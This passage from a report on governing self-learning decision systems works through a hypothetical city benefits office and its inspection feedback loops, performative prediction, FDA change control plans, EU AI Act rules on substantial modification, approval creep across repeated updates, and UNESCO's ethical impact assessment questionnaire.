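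In the first month it expects to find 12 irregularities in the first district and 10 in the second, so the first gets 12/22 of the next month's inspections, or 54.5 per cent. That is the share its rate would warrant if inspections should be proportional to irregularities. But the following month the first district has both a higher rate and more inspections, and the office counts its advantage twice. If *p* is the first district's share, the odds for the next month are

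0.12*p* / 0.10(1 − *p*) = 1.2 × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds therefore grow by a factor of 1.2 every month. After twelve months they are 1.2¹², or about 8.9 to 1.

| Months of retraining | First district's share | Inspections in each district | Expected finds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100 and 100 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 109 and 91 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 63.3% | 127 and 73 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 74.9% | 150 and 50 | 23.0 |
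| 12 | 89.9% | 180 and 20 | 23.6 |

After a year, an honest household in the first district is about nine times as likely to face an inspection as one in the second, although irregularities are only 1.2 times as common in the first. The equal split that the assessors saw before launch was sound. The last column of the table would reassure a manager, because the system finds slightly more irregularities every month. If the city cared only about the number of finds, it would send every inspector to the first district. Choosing 54.5 per cent instead is a decision about fairness, which the assessors have to make and defend.

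The office can remove the runaway effect by dividing each district's finds by its number of inspections. After twelve months it expects 21.6 finds from 180 inspections in the first district and 2 from 20 in the second. These are rates of 12 and 10 per cent, so the first district's share of the next month's inspections returns to 12/22, or 54.5 per cent, however uneven the inspections had become.

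In practice, 20 inspections are very few, and there is a 12 per cent chance that they find no irregularity. The second district would then get no inspections the next month, and the office could never revise its estimate. To prevent this, the office would have to guarantee each district a minimum number of inspections. The division also works only because the office in this example picks households at random within each district. If it picked those with the highest scores, as the real system would, it would learn little about the other households from the share of inspections that find something.

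### Drift, and changes the system causes itself

The true rates in the two districts stayed the same all year, so the city itself did not drift at all, but the training data changed every month. An assessor needs to tell these situations apart. Let *x* be a claimant's file and *y* the truth about whether it contains an irregularity. The probability of seeing a particular combination is

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

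Drift can change either factor, *P*(*x*) or *P*(*y* | *x*). If rents rise and more families move, *P*(*x*) changes because the office receives different files. If the city simplifies its form and movers make fewer mistakes, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes because the same file is now less likely to contain a mistake. A feedback loop can change which cases the office investigates without changing either factor. The training data then follow *P*(*x*, *y* | investigated), and the previous version of the system determines which cases are investigated.

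It is hard to separate the possible causes of the Dutch nationality indicator's falling weight on the scorecard. The tax authority thought the indicator had lost its predictive value partly because better public information and a better application form had reduced mistakes, which would be a change in *P*(*y* | *x*). But the model had also received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, so it may have corrected an early overestimate.

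Retraining is the usual remedy for drift and makes sense when outside conditions have changed, but it continues the feedback loop if the system's own selections caused the drift.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. If the benefits office stops a family's payments for six weeks, the family may fall behind with the rent, move again and send in its next form late, all of which would raise its next score.

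In their notation *θ* stands for the settings of a model, and *D*(*θ*) for the data that arise when an organisation uses that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D* is fixed. Here each retraining fits a new model to the data its predecessor produced:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the smallest average error on *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on data that results from its own use gives the same model, because no other model would fit that data better.

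Suppose, as a simplified example, that 10 per cent of a bank's customers would default if it charged no extra interest for risk, and that the extra interest charged for each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. The bank predicts 10 per cent, charges accordingly, and 15 per cent default. It retrains the model, which now predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 20 per cent. The model's forecast then matches the default rate exactly, but the bank's own charges cause half of the defaults.

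Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* measures how much the data change when the model changes, *γ* how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and *β* how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the model change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For the bank, with squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2 and *ε* is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

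If the condition fails, the model's predictions may never settle, however often it is retrained. Suppose an office phones every household whose predicted risk of making a mistake is at least 50 per cent. Each call prevents a mistake, and every household that isn't phoned makes one. If the model predicts no risk, the office phones nobody and every household makes a mistake. The retrained model then predicts that every household will make a mistake, so the office phones them all and none does. The next model predicts no risk again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

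Stability is also a weak reason to approve a system. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point from the performative optimum, the model with the smallest error on the data it produces. In the bank example, the average squared error at the stable point is 0.16. If the bank predicted no risk and charged nothing extra, 10 per cent of customers would default and the error would be 0.10. The researchers proved that the two points lie close together when the data depend only weakly on the model and the error function meets certain conditions. But even the optimum only minimises prediction error. If the bank's charges had a stronger effect, the most accurate model could be one that causes every customer to default, because a certain outcome is easy to predict.

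### Later tests of the theory

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem in a simulation that combined real credit records with invented borrower reactions. Later work casts doubt on how often the condition for convergence holds in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" because organisations use cut-offs. If a doctor treats patients above a certain risk, for example, a small change in the model can move a patient across the line and abruptly change the outcome. Farina and Perdomo cite field evidence of such jumps in medicine, education and online search. The benefits office also has a cut-off, at the 200th-highest score.

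The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that, even if the conditions hold, retraining gets closer and closer to the stable point but reaches it only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates become small. An office that reports ever smaller changes between versions may therefore be close to a stable point, but that point could be the equivalent of the bank's 20 per cent.

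Farina and Perdomo propose avoiding the instability by keeping several models and drawing one at random for each prediction. A stable mixture always exists, however abruptly people or outcomes react. In the worst case, the number of models the organisation must try out to find one grows roughly with the number of adjustable weights. An office that uses 30 weights and releases one new version a month would probably need years. As with continuous learning, identical files could also get different scores on the same day, which a benefits office would find hard to justify to a family that lost its payments.

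Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derived limits on how well a model trained on people it has influenced will work for others, and illustrated them with real data on assigning people to job training. They found a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the predictions come true among the people in the sample but fail in the wider population. A benefits office that tests each version only on investigated claims could therefore get excellent test results from a model that fails on other claims. Retraining on such distorted samples can still improve the guarantees, so the theory does not support a general ban on retraining.

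### What an assessor has to ask

An assessor of the benefits office should begin with the records that the system treats as correct. An "irregularity" may be a false statement, an honest mistake, a missing reply or a document that the office lost, and the system cannot tell these apart if investigators use one code for all of them. The assessor can have someone else re-judge a sample of past findings, and check whether the training data include decisions later overturned on appeal.

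The assessor must also find out who never appears in those records. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, introduced in 2017, learned from people whom the city had already investigated, according to the teaching site 1619 Education. The benefits office likewise has findings only on people it chose to inspect. It could partly fill this gap by choosing 20 of its 200 monthly inspections at random, without suspending anyone's payments for them. That would give 240 unbiased findings a year, enough to reveal a large error in the system's estimates for the city. But 240 is far too few to confirm a difference between 12 per cent in one district and 10 per cent in another, which takes about 3,800 random inspections in each. The office therefore has no good reason to base its choice of inspections on so small a difference, and could forbid this in its limits on later changes.

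Finally, the assessor has to ask how the office's own actions affect the next month's data. The system may count the consequences of a needless suspension as evidence against the family. The office can test for this by comparing the later scores of honest households it investigated with those of similar households it did not investigate. If the investigated families' scores rise, the office should stop using the affected indicators for them, or keep paying the benefit until an investigator finds something wrong.

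## Approving future changes in advance, 2019 to 2026

An assessor who cannot test future versions of a self-learning system can still examine the rules for changing it. A change plan sets out which changes an organisation may make after launch, how it must test each one, and when it must withdraw a version. A regulator or another assessor approves the plan before the system goes into use. The most developed example comes from US medical device regulation.

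### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices may go on sale. Before 2019, it had typically authorised only locked software, and a manufacturer that wanted to change the algorithm would probably have needed another review. In a discussion paper that year, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the agency suggested reviewing expected changes together with the original device.

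The manufacturer would submit a plan in two parts. The first describes how the software may change, setting a "region of potential changes" around the original. The second is a protocol for making those changes safely. It explains how the manufacturer will choose new training cases and settle the right answer for each, which parts of the algorithm retraining may alter, and what results a new version must achieve. The manufacturer also has to keep the test cases separate from the training cases, because passing a test is weak evidence if the software was tuned to it. The protocol also covers the release, including whether every hospital gets the same version and how users will be told about it.

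One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm that sounds when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the alarm detects, does not fall. If a retrained version achieves this on fresh test data, the manufacturer releases it without another review, updates the label and tells the users.

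In a variation, retraining leaves both figures unchanged, but the new version can recognise an emergency 15 minutes before it begins. The manufacturer could not simply release it as an alarm that predicts emergencies, because a prediction means something different to a nurse than a detection does, and the planned tests do not cover prediction. The limit on pre-approved changes therefore depends on what the output means as well as on how accurate it is.

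A plan can allow some changes of use. For example, software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays may start alerting nurses as well as radiologists once its accuracy passes a stated threshold. But a skin-cancer app for dermatologists cannot become an app for patients under its existing plan, because the plan did not consider the risks of patients using it alone. Similarly, the benefits office's plan could let retraining change which claims investigators open first, but require a new assessment before the office uses the score to refuse claims outright.

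### The plan's three parts

The FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full. Congress gave it explicit authority over change plans in 2022, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts. The table shows what the benefits office might put in each.

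| Part of the plan | What it must settle | Possible entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes the organisation may make | Monthly retraining may adjust the weights of existing indicators. It may not add indicators or raise the number of investigations. |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and introduce each change | Someone re-checks a sample of findings before training. The office keeps the old version if the new one fails a test. |
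| Impact assessment | What benefits and risks the changes bring, and how to limit the risks | The office estimates wrong flags among families who recently moved, and says how it will protect their rent payments. |

Once the FDA has approved a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. In slides on a 2024 draft for all kinds of device, FDA staff said the protocol needs "pre-defined" acceptance criteria. Otherwise a manufacturer could decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

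Manufacturers have a reason to write broad plans, because any change they leave out may require another application. In its 2024 draft, the FDA said a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A plan allowing "improvements based on new data" would not meet this standard, and neither would a plan for a benefits system that allowed any retraining that increased the number of irregularities found.

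### Do authorised devices learn continuously?

In practice, almost all advance approval concerns software that stays locked between updates. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and such devices are generally locked once they are on the market (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *AEGIS*, 2026). There may be exceptions, but in the known example of an update under a pre-approved plan, one locked version replaced another.

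Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original device. They used each patient's data for either training or testing, but not both. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears). The developers also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients, to check that the new one was not worse in any subgroup by more than an agreed margin.

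Change plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had one. More than half of these were in radiology. The American experience supports periodic retraining with a test before each release. It offers little evidence about software that changes with every case, so an assessor should not treat the FDA's approval of change plans as approval of continuous learning.

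### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, so the provider has to repeat the conformity assessment. Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose.

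These rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and many medical devices. The benefits system would probably count as high-risk too. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the rules for recruitment and benefits will not apply until December 2027.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that goes on learning are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains this exception and describes the learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That phrase fits continuous learning better than monthly retraining that an engineer starts by hand. The difference may not matter much, because Article 3(23) exempts any change that the provider planned in the first assessment,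 automatic or not.

The recital and the article also set slightly different thresholds for a new assessment. Under the recital, an unplanned change requires one if it "may affect" compliance, while under the article it does so only if compliance "is affected". A cautious provider would follow the recital, but a provider that wants to avoid a new assessment could rely on the article, which is the binding text, and argue that nobody has shown any effect yet.

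Afdideh and colleagues found no European procedure equivalent to the FDA's change plan. The main difference is that in the United States the regulator reviews the plan, although its guidance on what to include is not binding. The EU lets providers of most high-risk software outside regulated products, including recruitment and benefits systems, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The company that wants to retrain the benefits system would therefore judge whether its own plan is good enough.

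The Act does place other duties on providers of learning systems. Article 13 requires them to list the planned changes in the instructions for use, so the benefits office would at least know what retraining may alter. Article 15 requires them to develop the system so as to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

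The benefits software company could meet part of this duty by correcting for the number of inspections in each district, but only the city can carry out random inspections. Article 15 puts the duty on the provider, while the data that would reveal the problem depend on the deployer's decisions, so a contract between them would have to address this.

Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for monitoring their systems after launch. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check whether it still complies. If it does not, Article 20 requires them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Monitoring matters more in Europe than in a scheme where a regulator has approved every permitted change, because it may be the only time anyone compares a later version of the system with the promises made about the first.

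### When does a recruitment tool become a new system?

The boundary between a routine update and a substantial modification is hard to draw in practice. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explores it through a fictional retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper. The paper's recommendations favour leaving room for routine updates, as one would expect from such members, but its examples are still useful.

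In the clearest case, the retailer's personnel department starts using the tool to decide on promotions. It feeds the tool performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used in training or testing, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the vendor did not plan for any of these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. Because the retailer made them, it would take on the legal duties of a provider.

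CERRE then takes the case apart into smaller changes, and the answers become less certain:

| Change | Who makes it | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks applicants for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | The data and functions stay the same, but the vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level shop jobs. |
| The tool retrains on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. |
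| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, using the vendor's settings | Nobody changes the code or the training data, but different people reach the shortlist. |
| A newer general-purpose model replaces the one inside the tool | Vendor | The purpose stays the same, but predictive accuracy changes significantly. |

A test based on code or data would miss the effect of this change of settings. Suppose the tool scores an applicant 70 for skills and 40 for availability in the evenings. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, the applicant gets 64 points and clears a cut-off of 60. If the retailer makes the weights equal and lowers the cut-off to 58, the same applicant gets 55 points and is rejected. Parents of young children would be among those affected. Retraining on a year of similar applications might change the results much less.

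In all these cases, much depends on what the vendor put in its first assessment. CERRE points out that vendors can choose how broad to make it. A vendor that tested the tool for every kind of job and every setting its customers can select could let them make these changes freely. If it tested only one use, its customers would have to work out whether their changes had made them providers. The broad assessment is better for applicants only if the vendor ran the tests. If the vendor could list many changes as "foreseen" without giving results for each, it would be exempt from reassessment and applicants would be no better protected.

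CERRE wants the European Commission to publish criteria for deciding which changes are substantial, along with lists of examples. Its proposed criteria include new functions that create or increase risks, and significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or how well people can interpret the results. Under these criteria, retraining that made the tool worse for older applicants could count as substantial even if total accuracy stayed the same. This would improve on a test of total accuracy alone, provided that the retailer measures how well the tool works for older applicants.

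### A hospital where one update disturbs the others

A change plan usually covers one product, but hospitals and public bodies often connect several. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set the threshold for raising an alarm on the ward afterwards. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on System C's output. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment.

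The vendor of System A then releases an update trained on data from more patients and more recent ones. The update is more accurate for elderly people, and it is probably not a substantial modification because the vendor's change plan covers it. But the developers of Systems B and C tested their products with the old risk scores.

Suppose an update lowers an 80-year-old patient's estimated risk from 12 to 8 per cent, although the patient's condition is the same. System C sets tight alarm limits for everyone above 10 per cent, so this patient now gets looser limits, and nurses may hear about a deterioration later. System D might then move the patient out of intensive care sooner because System C has raised no alarm. The new estimate is more accurate, but the update can cause harm because System C's developers chose the 10 per cent threshold to suit the old scores, which were too high.

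The vendor of System A has kept to its plan. The other three vendors have changed nothing, so they have no reason to reassess their products. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible. It points to Article 72, which requires providers to monitor interaction with other AI systems where relevant. But the vendor of System A may not know which systems receive its scores, and the Act provides little guidance on how the companies should inform one another.

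The hospital is the only party that can see the whole chain. It could run the new version of System A alongside the old one for a few weeks, feed both sets of scores into copies of Systems B, C and D, and look for patients whom the chain would treat differently. The benefits office would need the same precaution if it passed its risk scores to another department, such as one that decides how quickly to collect debts.

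### Repeated approval

A plan that works for one update can still fail over a series of them, for two statistical reasons. One is that a test repeated often enough will eventually give a wrong answer by chance. Suppose the benefits office checks every month whether its system has become worse, and the check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong all year and the monthly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

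1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

or 46 per cent. If the office runs the check separately for five groups of claimants, it makes 60 checks a year and the chance rises to 95 per cent. It could cut the yearly figure to 5 per cent by allowing each of twelve monthly checks a false-alarm rate of only 0.43 per cent, but then it would also miss more real problems.

The same calculation applies to wrong approvals. If a test lets through 5 per cent of bad versions and the company submits a bad version every month, the chance that at least one gets through within a year is again 46 per cent.

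The other reason is that small permitted losses add up. Suppose the plan allows each new version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the one before. A system that starts at 85 per cent can fall to 84, then 83, and reach 77 after eight updates that all complied with the plan. Manufacturers need some margin because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, but the plan has to specify what the margin is measured against.

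Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem, which drug researchers call "bio-creep", in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They simulated a medical test and a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions. A version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than five points worse, and at least one was better. The researchers compared several rules for deciding which earlier version the new one has to match.

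In one simulation, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. Each step looked like a reasonable trade, but both measures fell over time. In other simulations, the proposals went through better and worse periods, or improved steadily because the manufacturer trained the model on more and more data. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end, in per cent.

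| Proposals | Must match the latest version | Must match the first version | Must match every approved version | No updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | 71.5 | 77.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Better and worse periods | 80.1 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 69.7 |
| Growing training data | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 57.4 |

Requiring each proposal to match only the latest version allowed performance to decline gradually. Out of 1,000 ill patients, the final test would miss about 73 more than the original. Requiring a match with only the first version prevented this decline, but it did badly when the proposals fluctuated, because a poor first version is easy to beat and the manufacturer could undo later improvements. The stricter rule, which compares each proposal with every version approved so far and also limits the build-up of chance errors, did reasonably well in all three cases.

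With growing training data, the model's sensitivity averaged 82.5 per cent over the whole run under the strict rule, against 92.2 per cent under a rule that approved every update. Refusing all updates was far worse, though this model had started with only 20 training cases and so had more to gain than usual from updates. The simulations therefore support learning under a good rule more than locking the system.

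The strict rule failed when the versions' relative performance kept changing. A version that was worse on average could look better when tested, and sensitivity under the rule averaged 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent with no updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, but a change in the data is one of the main reasons to retrain.

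Feng and colleagues acknowledged that even their strict rule cannot limit errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. For a regulator that wants both lasting protection and fast approval of good updates, they suggested that experts might carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. CERRE suggests that the European Commission's AI Office could consider including a similar periodic check in its guidance, to determine whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification. The AI Office would have to weigh the benefit against the extra compliance work. The eight-point example is a strong argument for the check, because without one a provider could avoid a new conformity assessment indefinitely by dividing one large change into small ones.

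### Can the benefits office run these tests?

The simulations assume that the monitoring data represent everyone the system is used on, but the benefits office mostly has findings on claims that the system selected. It can measure how many of the 200 flagged claims contain an irregularity, but only imprecisely. If the true share is 25 per cent, chance alone will often move the monthly result by up to six points in either direction.

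The office would need about 23,000 investigations for each version to detect a fall from 25 to 24 per cent with reasonable confidence. At 200 investigations a month, this would take more than nine years, but each version runs for only one month. Nobody could therefore enforce a plan that limits each retraining to a loss of one percentage point, even though the limit would look strict.

Larger shifts are much easier to detect. Suppose that 30 of the 200 investigations each month normally result from wrongly flagging families who recently moved, and that the office must reassess the system if the number exceeds 40. Random variation alone would push the number above 40 in about 2 per cent of months, or a little less than once in four years. If the monthly average doubled to 60, the number would exceed 40 in the first month more than 99 per cent of the time. The office would do better to set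 a few limits for changes of this size than to promise to detect smaller changes that it cannot reliably find.

Existing reporting systems do not fill the gap. The FDA's database of harmful events records individual incidents, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual decline in performance doesn't count as one. They built software that tests each new version of a medical model and decides whether to approve it, approve it with conditions, send it to clinicians or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, which is sensible because rejecting a bad update does not make the old version safe. If both versions have gone wrong, the benefits office needs a way to work without either, such as choosing claims at random until someone repairs the system.

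Their software also checks for drift. In a trial with real records from two hospitals, it raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital, and in batches of at least 500 it detected every switch to the other one. But it detects only changes in the inputs. If the benefits investigators started to treat late forms as irregularities, the claimants' files would look the same as before and the software would raise no alarm, although the next version would learn a different definition of an irregularity.

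### Harm that does not show in accuracy

A change plan can include limits for particular groups, as Fibresolve's did. These limits protect only the groups that somebody measures. The public summaries for 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity. Manufacturers may have tested more than they published, but doctors and patients cannot tell whether they did.

Ordinary accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A new version of the benefits system could wrongly flag fewer households in total but more households without savings, which cannot replace the missing rent money. It would still pass a test of total accuracy. The office could detect this because its investigators see the bank statements, but only if the plan requires them to record whether wrongly flagged households have savings and sets a limit on wrong flags for those without any.

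Changes in the office that uses the software can also cause harm. If the city dismisses some of its investigators and an investigation takes ten weeks instead of six, the 150 honest households together lose 1,500 weeks of payments, up from 900. The software has not changed, so the provider's change plan does not apply. The deployer has to cover such changes in its own assessment, and the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on people's rights separately.

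Borrowing the method from medicine raises a deeper problem, because the people who bear the risks are not always the ones who benefit. A patient who accepts the risk of a false alarm in intensive care also stands to benefit from the alarm, so the FDA can weigh benefits against risks largely on behalf of the same people. An honest tenant gains little from being investigated, while the recovered money goes to the city. An impact assessment that adds up the gains and losses could show a large net benefit every month and still not explain why these tenants should bear the losses. The assessment should address that question before launch, with the tenants present, because neither a regulator nor a software company can answer it by setting a threshold.

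A tenant who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know which version of the system made the selection. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list continuous learning among four features of AI that make it hard for an injured person to prove what caused the harm, even when the other side hands over its documentation and logs. The AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, generally at least six months. A family flagged in June might lose its home in the autumn and find a lawyer the following spring, when those logs may be gone. The change plan should therefore require the office and its supplier to keep every version, its training data and the reasons for approving it for as long as anyone can still appeal.

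## International assessment methods from UNESCO and the Council of Europe, 2021 to 2026

UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) have published assessment methods that start with the decision whether to use a system at all. This decision comes before a change plan, which governs the system's later versions.

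### What UNESCO asks of governments

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out common principles that UNESCO's 193 member states agreed on in November 2021 and apply voluntarily. It recommends that states set up a legal procedure for ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities. Assessments should cover benefits as well as risks, with special attention to people in vulnerable situations, and citizens should be able to take part. If a system may endanger human rights, its developers should test it widely before release, in real conditions if necessary.

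UNESCO also wants outsiders to review AI systems, and public authorities to keep monitoring the ones they use. In sensitive areas such as welfare, independent oversight bodies should monitor the systems' social and economic effects. Organisations should consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee the assessments.

Public authorities should assess the systems they already have as well as those they plan to buy. They should ask whether AI is appropriate, which method would suit the task, and whether using AI would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, the state should prohibit that use.

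### Is AI needed at all?

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire for governments. It begins with a description of the project, in which the project team states the system's aim and sector, how widely the team will use it, and which outside models or software it depends on. If the project extends an earlier one, the team also reports whether that project was assessed and what has changed since.

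One of these questions is whether users can opt out of the system's output, challenge it or reverse it. At the benefits office, the users are the investigators, who can disregard a score. The office could therefore answer yes even though no tenant can opt out. Questions about explanations and appeals for affected people come much later in the questionnaire.

The team then has to justify using AI. Under UNESCO's principle of proportionality, the AI method must be appropriate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and have a rigorous basis. The team explains whether it considered ways of reaching the goal without an algorithm, and whether a simpler AI method would do. ECP left its proportionality test until the sixth of eight steps. Testing proportionality early is better, because an organisation that has already paid for a system will be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't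 need one.

The benefits office could answer that its system finds more irregularities than random inspection and disturbs fewer honest households. If about 11 per cent of all claims contain an irregularity, 200 random inspections would find about 22 and disturb about 178 honest households, while the system finds 50 and disturbs 150. But if a fixed checklist of warning signs would find 44, the self-learning system adds only six finds a month. The office would then have to show that these six justify the feedback loop, the testing of twelve versions a year and the extra risk to families who move often.

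UNESCO does not ask for a separate justification for letting a system keep learning. The office can still provide one by comparing the learning system with a locked version, which serves as the simpler method. Such comparisons do not justify suspending payments during an investigation.

### Prohibited uses, roles and the people affected

UNESCO rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the team must also consider whether someone else could adapt the system for either purpose. The questionnaire does not define social scoring. The office's score concerns a single benefit, but the system would come much closer to social scoring if the city let schools or the police use the score to judge the same families. The office could reduce this risk by forbidding other departments to see the scores.

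UNESCO wants a person to make the final decision when its effects are hard to reverse. The benefits office would not meet this standard. An investigator decides whether a claim contains an irregularity, but the suspension takes effect before anyone has opened the file, and a family that loses its home as a result may not get it back. To comply, the office would need an official to decide on each suspension separately.

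The team also names the person with ultimate authority over the project and who is responsible for each part. In a positionality reflection, team members examine how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice. For example, officials with a regular salary may underestimate how much two missed benefit payments harm a household.

To make up for such gaps, the team writes a plan for involving the people affected. In it, the team sets out who has the least power to influence the system, how it will consult them, and how much their views will count. Tenants would at least know in advance whether they could change anything. But the team may state that tenants will have little influence and still carry on with the project.

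### Seven principles and four ratings

The second half of the questionnaire covers seven areas: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public understanding of AI. For each area, the team describes its safeguards and then lists possible benefits and harms.

The questions are often specific. Under fairness, the team reports whether it tested the system on different groups, including people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Under privacy, it explains whether each type of data is necessary. Under accountability, it states how long the organisation takes to review a complaint and correct a decision. For the tenants, a correction that takes more than six weeks comes too late to restore the payments during the investigation.

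The team rates each harm in four ways. The table applies UNESCO's categories to a needless suspension by the benefits office.

| Rating | Possible answers | A needless suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Moderate or minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Serious if the damage to the family is temporary, critical if it is significant and lasting |
| Scope | Who suffers the harm, directly or indirectly, and for how long | 150 households a month directly, and some of their landlords indirectly. Weeks for most, years for a family that loses its home |
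| Remediability | Very low, low, medium, high | Medium if the family has extra costs and stress, low if it has lasting financial losses |
| Likelihood | Low, medium, high, very high | Very high, because it happens every month |

In UNESCO's scheme, the severity of a harm consists of its gravity, scope and remediability. UNESCO adapted this scheme from methods for assessing how businesses affect human rights.

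The likelihood rating is easy to misuse. The office is virtually certain to suspend somebody's payments needlessly next month, but the chance for any particular household is 150 in 20,000, or 0.75 per cent, which sounds low. UNESCO defines likelihood as the probability that the impact will occur, which favours rating the chance that at least one household is affected, but an office that wanted a better result could rate the chance for a single household instead.

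Unlike Canada's questionnaire, UNESCO's has no total score, so good privacy protection cannot offset a serious risk of eviction. But no rating obliges the organisation to take any particular action, and even a harm rated catastrophic and very likely does not automatically end the project.

For each harm, the team must also describe the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately. It separately lists cases that call for investigation and redress, and justifies how long redress would take. These entries are especially useful for a self-learning system because they apply to whichever version is running. The benefits office could promise to stop the software if families who recently moved receive more than 40 wrong flags in a month, or if a new version goes into use untested.

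However, UNESCO does not require the team to quantify these cases. An office could write "a serious malfunction", and people could later disagree about whether one had occurred.

### Buyers and suppliers

UNESCO wrote the questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI systems, although developers can use it too. These officials should answer what they can and turn to others for the rest. UNESCO gives the example of a team that doesn't own the data and doesn't yet know what the system will look like. Such a team can describe the project, justify the use of AI and assign some of the roles. It can send most of the other questions to the companies competing for the contract and use their answers to choose among them.

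In another example, a public body buys an image recognition system that will use the body's own pictures. The body can also answer most of the privacy questions and some of the data quality questions. The benefits office is in a similar position because it owns the claim files and the investigators' findings. The software company would have to explain how it tested the model and what retraining changes.

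This division gives the buyer some power. Before signing, the city can reject a company that refuses to explain how it retrains its software, or write the necessary safeguards into the contract. Both will be much harder a year later, when the office depends on the software. The city should still check the answers, because companies that want the contract have a reason to make their products look safe.

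Feedback loops may go unnoticed if the company and the city answer separately. The company knows how findings alter the model, but may not know that investigators use the same code for false statements and lost documents. The city knows how its investigators record cases but not what the software learns from them, so both could truthfully report that they see no problem. UNESCO considers open discussion with the supplier essential, and the benefits office needs it most for the questions on training data.

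UNESCO also lets teams adjust the level of detail to the project's size, expected effects and urgency. Size and expected effects are sensible criteria, but urgency is a worse reason for a short assessment, because a city in a hurry to recover money can harm just as many tenants.

### What UNESCO asks about learning after launch

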